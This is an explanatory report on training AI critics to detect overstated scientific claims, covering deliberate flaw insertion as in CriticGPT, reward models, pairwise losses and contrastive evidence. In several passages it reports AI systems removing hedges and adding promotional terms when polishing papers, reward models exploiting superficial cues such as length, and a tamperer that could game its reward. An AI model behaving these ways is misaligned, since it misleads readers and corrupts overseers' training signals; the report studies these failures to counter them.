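The added edits helped with some errors more than others. With the most successful set, the F1 score (which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, and has a maximum of 1) rose from 0.73 to 0.80 for unsupported entities, such as a reference to the wrong figure. It stayed at 0.80 for overgeneralised scope and fell from 0.84 to 0.83 for unsupported causes. If the test split kept the proportions of the training data, it had only about 60 scope errors and 28 causal ones, so these small differences could be due to chance. Still, the overall improvement came mainly from errors other than overstatement.

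### Checks for each edit

Whoever makes the edits, each one should pass four checks before anyone decides whether the result is overstated.

1. **Only one component of strength has changed.** A word-by-word comparison should show no differences outside the target phrase. Changing "may be associated with" to "reduces" fails this check, because it removes a hedge and also adds a cause. A team can keep such an edit if it records both changes.
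2. **Facts and numbers are the same.** A program can compare the figures and names in both versions, ignoring any name that the edit was meant to remove. This check rules out inflating the 20-point gap in the nurses' survey to 40, which would be a factual error.
3. **The text is fluent.** A clumsy sentence reveals that someone has tampered with it.
4. **Strength has risen by an agreed number of steps.** A team can then compare small overstatements with large ones.

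Mechanical editing often produces awkward text. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which inserts errors into papers to test AI reviewers, checks whether each altered passage is well formed when read alone and rejects any that looks like a typing mistake. Malformed edits can still arise. If the software marks only part of a number for replacement, for example, the result can have two exponents in a row, which a reviewer could flag without understanding the paper.

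In the same work, the preferred errors are those that a specific passage contradicts, and statements that are merely unsupported count as a weakness in the data. That standard is too strict for overstatement, since nothing in the nurses' survey contradicts "walking reduces poor sleep". It is better to require that someone can point to the passage that limits the claim, such as the sentence in the methods that describes a single questionnaire.

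For causality, the steps can come from the four-step scale that Wright and others use. Replacing "may be associated with fewer" with "may reduce" raises the claim by one step. Replacing "is associated with fewer" with "reduces" raises it by two, although the wording is about as certain as before. This happens because the scale's upper steps combine causality with certainty.

Certainty and scope have no equally standard scale, so a team has to write its own. A certainty scale might run from "may be" through "is probably" to "is", and a population scale from "nurses at this hospital" through "nurses" to "adults". Steps on different scales are not comparable. For example, moving from one hospital's nurses to all adults may overstate a claim far more than replacing "is probably" with "is".

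Automatic filters can also discard good edits. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) had a language model rewrite social-media claims in set ways, and 96.7% of the rewrites contained the intended change. Three human annotators then judged whether each rewrite kept the main claim and sounded natural, and a rewrite counted as valid only if all three agreed that it did. Among 20 rewrites that added typing errors, the model used as a filter accepted no invalid ones but rejected nearly half of the valid ones. If a filter is this strict with subtle edits, the training set will contain mostly obvious ones.

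### Pairs from ordinary revision

Writers also strengthen claims without being asked to insert an error. For *A Corpus of Sentence-level Revisions in Academic Writing*, Tan and Lee (2014) compared the first and last versions of papers posted in 2011 on arXiv, an online archive where authors can update their papers. They collected 108,000 pairs of matching sentences from abstracts and introductions. In one pair, "the algorithm is studied" became "the algorithm is proposed".

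Nine crowd workers then judged each of 500 pairs. They could mark the later sentence as stronger, weaker or unchanged, or say they could not tell. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.242. For 386 pairs, at least five workers agreed on one of the first three answers. The majority judged the later sentence stronger in 194 of these pairs, weaker in 93 and unchanged in 99.

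The workers' comments help explain the low agreement. Many took a more specific sentence to be a stronger one, despite instructions not to count added detail. They also paid little attention to scope. In one mathematical pair, the revision added a condition, so the result covered fewer cases, yet most workers called the new version stronger. The two-to-one ratio of stronger to weaker revisions may partly reflect this tendency to treat detail as strength.

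Tan and Lee chose non-experts because they wanted to know how the public reads scientific statements. Experts might agree more. Their definition of "stronger" is broader than claim strength because it includes adding evidence or justification, which can make a claim better supported instead of overstated.

Afrin and Litman (2019), in *Annotation and Classification of Sentence-level Revision Improvement*, adapted the method to student essays. Seven workers judged whether each of 940 revisions improved a sentence, and their agreement was similarly low, with a kappa of 0.201. When Afrin and Litman trained classifiers on these labels, the difference in length was always among the five most useful features. Their best classifier tended to predict "better" for longer revisions and "not better" for shorter ones. A better revision is not necessarily a stronger one, but a critic trained on labels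 like Tan and Lee's could similarly learn to predict "stronger" for revisions that add length.

Language models can produce many more examples of unrequested strengthening. In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) gave two OpenAI models three suitably hedged paragraphs with the data behind them, and asked for versions "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". A revision counted as drift if it added a number absent from the data, added a superlative or other promotional term, or removed a hedge. In the "gated" condition, they also instructed the models to stay within the evidence.

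| Model | Instructions | Superlatives added | Hedges removed | Revisions that drifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Ungated | 54 | 96 | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Gated | 0 | 29 | 19 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | Ungated | 2 | 55 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | Gated | 0 | 11 | 9 of 15 |

All 45 ungated revisions drifted. The more capable GPT-5.2 added almost no superlatives but removed slightly more hedges per revision than GPT-4o-mini (about 3.7 versus 3.2). If newer models follow this pattern, a critic trained to look for boosters such as superlatives will miss most of the overstatement they introduce.

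Jha and colleagues call this test preliminary, and it supports only a narrow conclusion. The 45 revisions are repeated attempts at just three paragraphs, which they wrote themselves. The scoring counts words, so it doesn't measure whether the data justified removing a hedge. The request also asked for "compelling" prose, which comes close to asking for stronger claims. When Liao and colleagues asked models only to polish a paragraph, the models softened between 3% and 11% of the claims, and requests to prepare for peer review mostly led to more softening. The direction and amount of drift probably depend heavily on the request.

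Pairs like these may still be closer to natural overstatement than pairs made by requesting specific types of edit. A writer who wants a paper to sound compelling may drop one hedge, leave another and widen the population a claim covers. The result reflects the changes writers and models make when they try to impress, and how often they make each kind.

These revisions give less control over what changes. Nobody has recorded which change raised the claim's strength, and the same revision may also fix grammar, reorder clauses or add information. In Tan and Lee's corpus, the evidence may have changed too, since authors sometimes add experiments between versions, and the new evidence may justify a bolder sentence. Pairs from a language model avoid that problem because the data stay fixed, but all the revised versions share the model's style, which can become an edit artifact. Because no one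 specified the change, a person has to judge both versions against the evidence.

Liao and colleagues' experiment suggests a way to get pairs in which the overstatement is natural. Among the claims that GPT-6-astra had changed, their two annotators agreed that 20 were overstated or contradicted by the paper's results, and both considered all 20 changes warranted. When the original sentence was overstated, it can serve as the overstated example and the model's rewrite as the sound one. A critic could still learn to recognise the model's style, but in these pairs the sound version would have that style.

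## Inserting flaws deliberately, as in the training of CriticGPT

Tampering leaves a record of the flaw, which ordinary revision does not, because the person who inserts the flaw also describes it. Its best-known use is in programming, where OpenAI used it to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that reads a question and an answer in code and comments on the answer's faults (McAleese, Pokorny et al., *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). In one example, the code was supposed to open files only inside a directory called "/safedir", but it checked only that the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a directory with a similar name would also pass.

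### How OpenAI inserted the bugs

The work fell to contractors, paid reviewers with a median of five years' experience in the programming language Python.

1. A contractor edits an answer written by ChatGPT to introduce a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered code three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once.
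4. The contractor compares four critiques of the altered code. Three come from models and the fourth is the contractor's own description of the bug. Each gets a rating from 1 to 7 for overall quality, and separate ratings for features such as whether it found the inserted bug and whether it invented others.
5. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict the contractors' overall rankings.
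6. The critic writes new critiques and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO then adjusts the critic so that it becomes more likely to write critiques that score highly.

Training requires scores for far more critiques than contractors could read, so a reward model supplies them. As a result, the critic learns what contractors prefer, which may differ from what is correct. For example, contractors tended to overrate their own descriptions, though they sometimes preferred a model's critique.

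OpenAI did not strictly enforce the third step, but McAleese and colleagues report that it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for critics and for the research team. If the critic finds a bug with probability *q* on each try, and the tries are independent, the bug passes the check with probability 1 − *q*³. It passes 87.5% of the time when *q* is 0.5, 27% when *q* is 0.9, and 3% when *q* is 0.99. The rule therefore mainly removes bugs that the critic almost always catches. OpenAI also updated the critic twice during data collection, so contractors later had to get their bugs past an early version of CriticGPT.

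### Why a known flaw helps

A contractor who has a description of a real bug can start comparing critiques by checking whether each one mentions it. OpenAI could have asked contractors to compare critiques of ordinary answers instead, but many of those contain no serious bug, and a contractor may not notice what a critique has missed or be able to check an obscure complaint.

Inserting bugs and describing them made the contractors' ratings more consistent. Contractors agreed more about whether a critique included the known bug than about its other qualities. They also agreed more about which of two critiques was better when the code had an inserted bug with a description than when the code was an ordinary low-rated answer.

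McAleese and colleagues then trained critics without any tampered code. These critics did much worse on inserted bugs and also on natural ones, which suggests that practice on inserted bugs teaches critics something more general. According to the paper, the likely reason is that less consistent ratings produced a worse reward model. This result calls for caution because GPT-4 scored the comparison in place of human raters, and because removing the tampered code, which made up most of the training data, may also have left the critics with much less to learn from.

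A later result is consistent with the idea that ordinary reviews are poor training for finding specific errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into recent astrophysics and machine learning papers. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found less than 3% of the errors in either field. The best systems tested found over 70%, but they use much larger models, so the kind of training may explain only part of the gap.

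### From inserted bugs to natural ones

OpenAI's natural test set consisted of bugs that ChatGPT had produced and a human rater had already caught. On this set, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human reviewers' 62.8% of the time, with a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 67%. On inserted bugs, they preferred models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

Inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find, so the human reviewers were stronger competition on natural bugs, and the drop doesn't mean that CriticGPT lost much of its skill there. A more informative comparison is with a version of ChatGPT that McAleese and colleagues trained with a similar amount of computing but on ordinary ChatGPT data. On natural bugs, CriticGPT was more thorough than this model and less prone to spurious complaints.

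The natural set contains only bugs that somebody had noticed. To look for others, the team ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the answer with its critique, and 24% of the time they said the problem substantially lowered their rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time. Some of the gap may exist because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and a persuasive critique may also sway a reviewer.

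Training on inserted bugs had a cost as well. CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. OpenAI partly made up for this with a search at the time of use, which generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + *b* × number of passages quoted,

where a larger bonus *b* favours longer critiques. These find more bugs but also contain more false alarms. An overstatement critic could develop the same kind of gap. If most of its training edits turn correlations into causes, it may learn to ignore a claim that goes from one hospital's nurses to all adults.

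Inserted flaws can be easier to catch than natural ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models on code that describes computer chips. The models missed 28 of 504 bugs in code written by language models, but only 9 of 504 bugs made by changing a single operator in the same designs. A swapped operator is one visible change in otherwise correct code, whereas OpenAI's contractors worked to get each bug past a critic. Replacing "may be" with "is" by rule is more like swapping an operator than writing the contractors' bugs.

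### Detecting the tampering itself

A critic might do well on altered code by detecting signs of editing. To check for obvious signs, OpenAI trained *discriminators*, classifiers that predict whether someone has tampered with a piece of code. Small models had difficulty with this even with a large amount of extra training data.

This is only partly reassuring, since accuracy rose steadily with model size and CriticGPT was a large model. It may have been able to use cues that small models missed. A high score would also be hard to interpret, because a discriminator can succeed either by finding the bug or by noticing that one line differs in style from the rest.

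In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, OpenAI's critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The cues the discriminator had learned were misleading in these cases, so the critics must have used other information. That may be because a discriminator gives a single verdict on the whole program, while a critic comments on several specific lines, any of which may contain the bug. McAleese and colleagues tentatively conclude that training a discriminator doesn't bring out all the information a model has learned. The 54% doesn't rule out some use of editing traces, because critics may have done better where the discriminator was right.

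People can find inserted bugs convincing too. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 programmers judged whether bugs were real or made by a language model, and were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. But a model trained on thousands of examples can learn patterns in inserted bugs that people may overlook. Strengthened claims often show much more obvious signs of having been altered than inserted bugs do.

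### Adapting the procedure to claims

Without special training, a model reviewer may reward overstatement. In *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025), researchers added statements to one article's abstract and conclusion that exaggerated its contribution without supporting data. The model then gave the article higher scores. The test covered only this article, which the model reviewed five times under each condition.

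A tamperer that inserts overstatements for training needs different instructions from those OpenAI gave its contractors. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) is a useful example. It inserts one flaw in the method into each description of a machine-learning experiment. A language model first plans the flaw from a list of facts about the experiment, then edits the text. Planning first helps to keep the change about the method and not the style. The median edit changes 2% of a description of about 1,050 words. Automatic checks then reject edits that leave the experiment effectively the same or that read unnaturally.

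For overstatement, the instructions could be as follows.

1. Read the evidence and find a specific limit on what it can support, such as a design that can't show causes.
2. Write down how the new claim will exceed that limit.
3. Edit the claim so that a reader who saw only the abstract would find it plausible.
4. Make the same change wherever the paper repeats the claim, so that the critic can't find it by comparing the abstract with the conclusion.
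5. Write the reference note, and have someone else check it.
6. Run the current critic three times and record how often it names the problem.

For a similar reason, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) lets a model alter several passages when it inserts errors that undermine a paper's central claims, so that the paper stays consistent.

The reference note replaces the contractor's description of the bug. In the invented survey of nurses, it might contain the following.

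| Part of the note | Content |
|---|---|
| Original claim | Among nurses at this hospital, daily walking may be associated with fewer reports of poor sleep |
| Altered claim | Among nurses at this hospital, daily walking reduces reports of poor sleep |
| What now exceeds the evidence | The causal verb "reduces" |
| What the evidence still supports | The group of nurses, and the fact that they reported their own sleep |
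| Passage that sets the limit | The methods section says that each nurse filled in one questionnaire, once |
| Explanation | Nurses who sleep well may have more energy to walk, and night shifts may affect both |
| Strongest supported wording | Daily walking is associated with fewer reports of poor sleep |

The row on what remains supported matters because the evidence may support some components of a claim but not others. James and colleagues call such a claim partially overstated. In this example, a critic that flags "nurses at this hospital" is mistaken, because the evidence supports that part of the claim.

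Raters can then score each critique by whether it names the mismatch between the claim and the evidence.

| Critique of the altered claim | Names the mismatch? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Each nurse answered once, so good sleepers may simply walk more. The data support 'is associated with'." | Yes | It gives both the faulty wording and the limit |
| "'Reduces' is too strong. Consider softer wording." | No | It finds the word but cites no evidence |
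| "All the nurses worked at one hospital." | No | This is true, but the claim covers only that hospital |
| "The trial had no control group." | No, and invents a problem | The study was a survey, not a trial |

The comment about softer wording is the most likely to cause trouble, because a hurried rater may give it credit for pointing to the right word even though a model could write it without seeing the survey. If such comments earn a high reward, the critic learns to look for strong verbs.

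Automatic judges can make a related mistake. In *ProReviewer* (2026), a language model judges whether a review has found an inserted error. The model receives the type of error, the altered claim and an explanation of why the claim is wrong, but it can still credit a remark on the same topic that misses the specific error.

A model can also give the wrong reason for a correct verdict. Ebadian and colleagues asked models which of two experiment designs was sounder, showing each pair in both orders. When a model was right in only one order, a judge given the hidden description of the flaw checked the model's explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 92% of these cases and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 75.7%. Scoring only the verdicts would have made the remaining cases look like successes.

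The scoring also has to penalise false alarms, because a critic can catch more flaws by complaining more. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. One version of GPT-5.5 wrote 704 comments and caught 66 of the errors, but nobody checked whether its other comments were correct. Zubeldia and colleagues instead gave each reviewer an unaltered copy of every paper and checked the reviewer's complaints. Overstatement training also needs unaltered claims to check for false alarms.

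### Checking a flaw that nobody can run

Programmers can often settle a dispute about a bug by running the code, but there is no equivalent test for whether a claim overstates its evidence. Even a later trial of walking would not show whether the original survey supported the claim.

The procedure can work without such a test. CriticGPT's reward came from contractors' ratings, and OpenAI wanted a method for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Without the test, though, there is no independent way to confirm that an inserted flaw is really a flaw.

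*Tampered ML* shows the effect with flaws in experimental methods, which nobody can confirm by running a short program either. Graduate-level reviewers examined 210 edited experiments, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate from this sample that 86% of the flaws in the benchmark are valid. In most of the cases they rejected, the reviewers agreed that the edit had changed the method but considered the new version a reasonable alternative or a trade-off. Someone checking a strengthened claim would probably also find it reasonable when the evidence is stronger than the author's hedge suggests.

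Reviewers also rejected flaws more often in the hardest items. They accepted 93% of the flaws when at least two of three leading models had identified the sounder design in both orders, but only 66% when all three had failed. Models can fail an item because its flaw is subtle or because there is no real flaw to find.

Keeping only the flaws that a critic misses at least once in three tries could therefore put many wrong labels in a training set. Suppose a tamperer makes 100 edits, of which 80 are real overstatements and 20 are warranted strengthenings. On each try, the critic flags a real overstatement 90% of the time and a warranted strengthening 30% of the time.

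| | Before the check | Chance of passing | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overstatements | 80 | 27% | About 22 |
| Warranted strengthenings | 20 | 97% | About 19 |

In this invented example, wrong labels rise from 20% of the edits to nearly half, even though the critic is quite good. Contractors who insert bugs have less of this problem because they can often show that the altered code fails.

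For claims, someone should therefore judge each edit against the evidence before the critic sees it, and that person should not be told how the critic performs. Keeping some edits that the critic always catches would also help, because these are more likely to be real overstatements. Using only edits that the study's design rules out would make the labels more reliable but give the critic little practice with subtler changes of scope.

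### Models that insert the flaws

The bugs that people insert differ from the mistakes that language models make on their own. McAleese and colleagues therefore suggested training models to insert bugs, hoping these would be closer to natural ones. Researchers have since done this in mathematics and programming.

In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' *SPC* (2025), two copies of a small model play against each other. One, the "sneaky generator", turns a correct step in a mathematical solution into a wrong one, and the other tries to detect the error. To confirm that the altered step is wrong, a third model finishes the problem several times from each version of the step. The pair counts only if the third model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one.

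After its initial training on steps that people had labelled, the critic reached 70.8% accuracy on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people had marked the errors. One round of the game raised this to 76.8%, and a second raised it to 77.7%. The generator did not produce the errors in ProcessBench, so some of the skill the critic learned from inserted errors must have carried over.

The opponents had to be fairly well matched. When the second round used a generator that beat the latest critic only 13.2% of the time, the critic's accuracy fell to 72.0%. The 77.7% came from using an earlier critic as the opponent, which the same generator beat 32.5% of the time.

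When Chen and colleagues trained a generator without using its failed edits as negative examples, the share of its edits that derailed the third model fell from 21.5% before training to 12.1%. A tamperer that strengthens claims would be more prone to this problem, because it has no third model to show that an edit went too far. If its only reward came from edits that the critic accepts, it could easily earn that reward by strengthening claims only as far as the evidence warrants.

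Other work supports training the tamperer instead of only prompting it. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025) found that training a generator against an opponent made its mathematical errors harder for other models to correct. In programming, *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) reports that plain prompts led to superficial one-line bugs. The equivalent when strengthening claims would be to delete "may" every time.

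Harder flaws are not necessarily more natural. *RXSynth* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on a smaller set of synthetic bugs, chosen for their similarity to real ones, worked better than training on a larger unfiltered set. Similarity may not be enough, though. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports failure even though the inserted errors covered nearly all of the model's own.

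Work on scientific papers has mostly used prompted models, and mostly to test reviewers rather than train them. *FLAWS* contains 713 pairs of papers and inserted errors, while SPOT, which collects natural errors that authors acknowledged, has 91, according to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026). Litvak's first set of errors was so basic that the models quickly caught them. He made the set harder partly by deleting information, and all seven errors that no system found were deletions. He also says that nobody knows how closely his errors resemble those in real papers.

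Ebadian and colleagues ask others not to train on their benchmark, and warn that a model trained on it may learn surface cues from its construction. Cai and colleagues trained on edited scientific sentences, but the model that made the edits was prompted rather than trained to do so. No published study appears to have trained one model to overstate findings and another to catch it. Anyone who tries will need a substitute for the third model in *SPC*. A language model could fill that role by judging whether each edit exceeds the evidence, but the tamperer would then earn a reward whenever the judge made a mistake.

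## Building the training set so that the evidence matters

Once a team has edited and labelled its claims, it has to arrange them into training examples. The arrangement depends on what the critic should output, and it determines whether the critic needs the evidence to answer correctly.

### Three forms of critic

| Form | What it reads | What it produces | What each training example needs |
|---|---|---|---|
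| Scoring critic | One claim and its evidence | A score or label | A judgement of how far the claim exceeds the evidence |
| Comparing critic | Two versions of a claim and their evidence | A choice of the stronger version | Only the order of the two versions |
| Writing critic | One claim and its evidence | A criticism that quotes both | The faulty words, the passage that limits them and an explanation |

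A scoring critic is the easiest kind to use because a reviewer can give it any claim from a paper, but its labels are harder to agree on. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) trains AI investigators to leave a case open when the file doesn't settle it. One automatic judge rated 35% of a trained model's answers as overstated, while Claude Sonnet 5 rated only 11% that way. Both judges ranked the models in the same order, which suggests that comparisons are more stable than absolute scores.

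Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, describe a common layout for a critic that compares two responses. The model reads a context and two responses, A and B, and answers "A" or "B". They swap the responses at random so that position does not predict the answer. Using this layout for overstatement requires somebody to write a second version of each claim, because a published abstract has only one. An answer of "A" or "B" also doesn't show whether either version goes beyond the evidence.

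A writing critic needs the most data, but the reference notes from tampering already contain most of it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) gives useful rules for this format in a prompt for a judge that checks a sentence from a medical answer against a quotation from a clinical guideline. The judge must treat the quotation as the only source of support, reason before giving a verdict, and settle the verdict before naming the type of shortfall. The user's question counts as context, so the judge does not fault a sentence for leaving out a patient group that the question already specifies. An overstatement critic needs a similar rule, because a sentence without "at this hospital" may follow one that names the hospital.

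Written criticisms can be too vague to depend on any evidence. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) trains a decoder to recover a prompt from the response to it. A team could train a similar decoder to predict which study a criticism is about. That would be impossible for a criticism like "consider softer wording". The decoder would only measure how specific a criticism is. In that paper, the decoder did little better than chance at telling preferred responses from rejected ones.

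All three forms work better with short, relevant evidence. Singamsetty and colleagues trained a classifier to label political claims as true, half-true or false. Its F1 score was 0.72 with fact-checkers' full explanations and 0.82 with one or two selected sentences. However, one of the selected sentences includes the words "the ad exaggerates", which reveals much of the answer. The evidence for an overstatement critic should therefore come from the study's methods and results and exclude anyone's comments on the claim.

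### The pairwise loss and its weakness

A team can also train a scoring critic from ordered pairs. The usual method minimises this loss for each pair:

L = −log σ( f(c⁺, e) − f(c, e) )

Here *c* is the original claim, *c⁺* is the strengthened claim and *e* is the evidence they share. The critic's score, *f*, should be higher for a more overstated claim. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns the strengthened claim's score minus the original's into a probability that the strengthened claim is more overstated. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is small when the probability is close to 1. If the scores are equal, the loss is about 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the strengthened claim scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

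Now suppose the critic ignores the evidence, so that f(c, e) = g(c) for some function *g* of the wording. The loss becomes

L = −log σ( g(c⁺) − g(c) ).

In the nurses' example, *g* could give 0 to any claim containing "may be associated" and 5 to any claim containing "reduces". The loss would be below 0.01, even though the critic had no access to the survey.

Even a critic that takes the evidence as input may not learn to use it. Suppose its score is a sum, g(c) + h(e), where c is the claim and e is the evidence. Both claims in a pair have the same evidence, so h(e) cancels in the loss and training doesn't improve it. For the same reason, these pairs don't teach the critic where to set a threshold for flagging a claim.

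Liu and colleagues prove a related result for reward models. When a superficial feature of the responses is perfectly correlated with their real quality, it is impossible to tell from the training data which of the two explains the preference. A model can exploit even a partial correlation. If 80% of preferred responses are longer than the rejected ones, it can reach 80% accuracy by always choosing the longer response. With strengthened pairs the correlation is perfect by design, because the version with the stronger wording is always labeled "more overstated".

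### The same claim with different evidence

The remedy is to add pairs that keep the same claim but change the evidence. Suppose a second invented study randomly assigns 120 nurses at the same hospital, 60 to walk for half an hour every day and 60 to carry on as usual. All of them comply, and afterwards 18 of the walkers (30%) and 30 of the others (50%) report poor sleep. The gap and its confidence interval are about the same as in the survey, but in this study the walkers were chosen at random.

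| Claim about nurses at this hospital | Survey | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Daily walking may be associated with fewer reports of poor sleep | Sound | Sound |
| Daily walking reduces reports of poor sleep | Overstated | Sound |

The original kind of pair compares the two claims in the survey column. The new kind compares the two entries for "reduces", and its loss is

L = −log σ( f(c⁺, survey) − f(c⁺, trial) ).

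A critic that uses only the wording gives "reduces" the same score for both studies, so its loss stays at 0.69 however long it trains. It can lower the loss only by using the difference between the studies.

The trial column gives a third kind of pair, a tie, because both claims are within the evidence. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use this loss for ties, where Δ is the difference between the two scores:

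L = −½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

The loss on the trial pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two claims' scores are equal. A critic that ignores the evidence must give the claims the same score difference, Δ, for the survey and the trial. Its combined loss on the two pairs is lowest, at 1.12, when Δ is about 1.1. A critic that reads the evidence can give the claims very different scores for the survey and equal scores for the trial, so its combined loss can approach 0.69.

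Srivastava and colleagues made most of their ties by attaching an irrelevant question to a pair of answers, so neither answer was useful. That method would produce wrong labels here. If two claims about nurses are paired with a study of bee colonies, the study supports neither, but the one that says "reduces" still makes a stronger claim than the one that says "may be associated". A pair of claims should count as a tie only when the evidence supports both.

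### Evidence that contrasting pairs help

The best evidence for this approach comes from fact-checking. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) introduced VitaminC, a dataset built mainly from Wikipedia edits that changed a fact. Where possible, annotators wrote two claims for each edit. The old sentence supported the first claim and refuted the second, and the new sentence did the reverse. For example, one edit raised the number of Toyota Priuses sold from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so the first claim was that sales were below 5 million and the second was that they were above it.

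A model trained on FEVER, the earlier fact-checking dataset, changed its verdict in 56% of cases when the evidence changed. Adding a large dataset of general reasoning about sentence pairs raised this to only 62%, while adding VitaminC raised it to 86%. Accuracy on FEVER itself fell by less than one percentage point. The gain was smaller on claims that other teams had written to fool fact-checkers, where accuracy rose from 62% to 69%. Many of the Wikipedia edits in VitaminC change a number, and a number is probably easier to match with a claim than a methods-section sentence about how a study chose its participants.

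Liu and colleagues achieved something similar for reward models by mixing responses from different prompts. They labelled a response written for the given prompt as better than one written for another prompt, and labelled two responses written for other prompts as tied. Accuracy on a standard test rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, though it fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on the reasoning questions. When they added a stock opening phrase to 10% of the preferred training responses, the model trained on mixed pairs learned to favour that phrase less than the ordinary model did.

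A critic could label all four entries in the nurses' table correctly without connecting the claim to the evidence. It could give one point for a causal verb and one for the word "questionnaire", then flag any claim with two points. VitaminC's two opposing claims also prevent this, as do studies that test two habits in different ways.

| Claim about nurses at this hospital | Walking assigned at random, coffee recorded in a survey | Coffee assigned at random, walking recorded in a survey |
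|---|---|---|
| Daily walking reduces reports of poor sleep | Sound | Overstated |
| Giving up coffee reduces reports of poor sleep | Overstated | Sound |

If the score is *g*(c) + *h*(e), *g* must be higher for the coffee claim to fit the first study and higher for the walking claim to fit the second, which is impossible. The critic can get all four right only if its score depends on how each study tested the habit named in the claim.

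### Where the contrasting evidence comes from

Two real studies of the same question make the most natural contrast, but few match closely enough. Editing the evidence is easier, and VitaminC's annotators did this for about a third of the dataset. In a scientific paper, the editor has to change every passage that reveals the design. For example, if a survey of nurses is edited into a trial that compares sleep after weeks of walking, the paper would contradict itself if it still said "each nurse filled in one questionnaire, once."

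Editing the evidence can also leave artifacts. One safeguard is to have the same model reword every evidence passage, including those whose facts stay the same. Another is to make some edits that turn an overstated claim into a supported one and others that do the reverse.

### Control edits

A critic can also learn to treat any edited claim as overstated. Control examples prevent this, because some are edited claims that are sound and others are plainly worded claims that nobody edited.

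| Control | Example | Evidence | Label | Shortcut it works against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of equal strength | "Nurses here who walk every day may be less likely to report sleeping badly" | Survey | Sound | Edited claims are overstated |
| Weakened until it fits | "Walking reduces reports" becomes "walking is associated with fewer reports" | Survey | Sound | Edited claims are overstated |
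| Weakened but still too strong | "Walking cures insomnia" becomes "walking may cure insomnia" | Survey | Overstated | Hedged claims are sound |
| Warranted strengthening | "May be associated" becomes "is associated" | Survey | Sound | Strengthened claims are overstated |
| Natural, plain and well supported | "Nurses assigned to walk reported less poor sleep than the others" | Trial | Sound | Claims without a hedge are overstated |

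Paraphrases need the same claim-strength check as any other edit. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a model asked to change only the style of an answer may also change its substance. Here, it might drop a "may" or turn "associated with" into "leads to".

Even so, training with each kind of control they tried worked better than training with none. One kind resembles the "weakened until it fits" edit. They rewrote the worse of two answers to match the better one in content but keep its own style, and labelled the pair a tie. Training with this control did best on a test of whether a model's judgements hold after changes such as paraphrasing.

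### A sample composition

Training on minimally edited examples, called counterfactually augmented data, has had mixed results. Much of this work concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) reports that examples edited by people raised the language model RoBERTa's accuracy on a different dataset to 71.0%, from 67.9% with the original examples alone. But Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found that a similar number of extra unedited examples helped just as much, and that edited data could make models less robust to difficult cases. In question answering, *CATfOOD* (2023) used edited examples written by language models and beat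 its baselines on five of six unfamiliar datasets.

Part of the explanation may be that editors change too few things. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) uses a simple mathematical model to show that a useful feature looks irrelevant if no edit changes it. If every edit turns a correlation into a cause, "nurses at this hospital" appears in both versions of each claim and never predicts the label. With the training set kept at 1,400 examples, including more types of edit raised accuracy on a different dataset.

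These findings favour a varied set with many unedited claims. The composition below is illustrative, and no experiment has tested its proportions.

| Claim | Evidence | Examples | Label | Reason for the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged original | Its own | 1,000 | Sound | Shows ordinary caution |
| The same hedged originals | Weakened | 1,000 | Overstated | Stops a hedge from guaranteeing approval |
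| Natural plain claim | Its own | 1,500 | Sound | Adds the justified bold claims that a hedged collection lacks |
| The same plain claims | Weakened | 1,500 | Overstated | Makes unedited wording too strong without a search for natural overstatement |
| Strengthened beyond the evidence | Its own | 2,000 | Overstated | Teaches the main fault, with several types of edit |
| Strengthened claims from the row above | Strengthened | 1,500 | Sound | Makes the evidence decide the label |
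| Warranted strengthening | Its own | 500 | Sound | Separates "stronger" from "too strong" |
| Paraphrase of equal strength | Its own | 500 | Half sound, half overstated | Spreads the editor's style over both labels |
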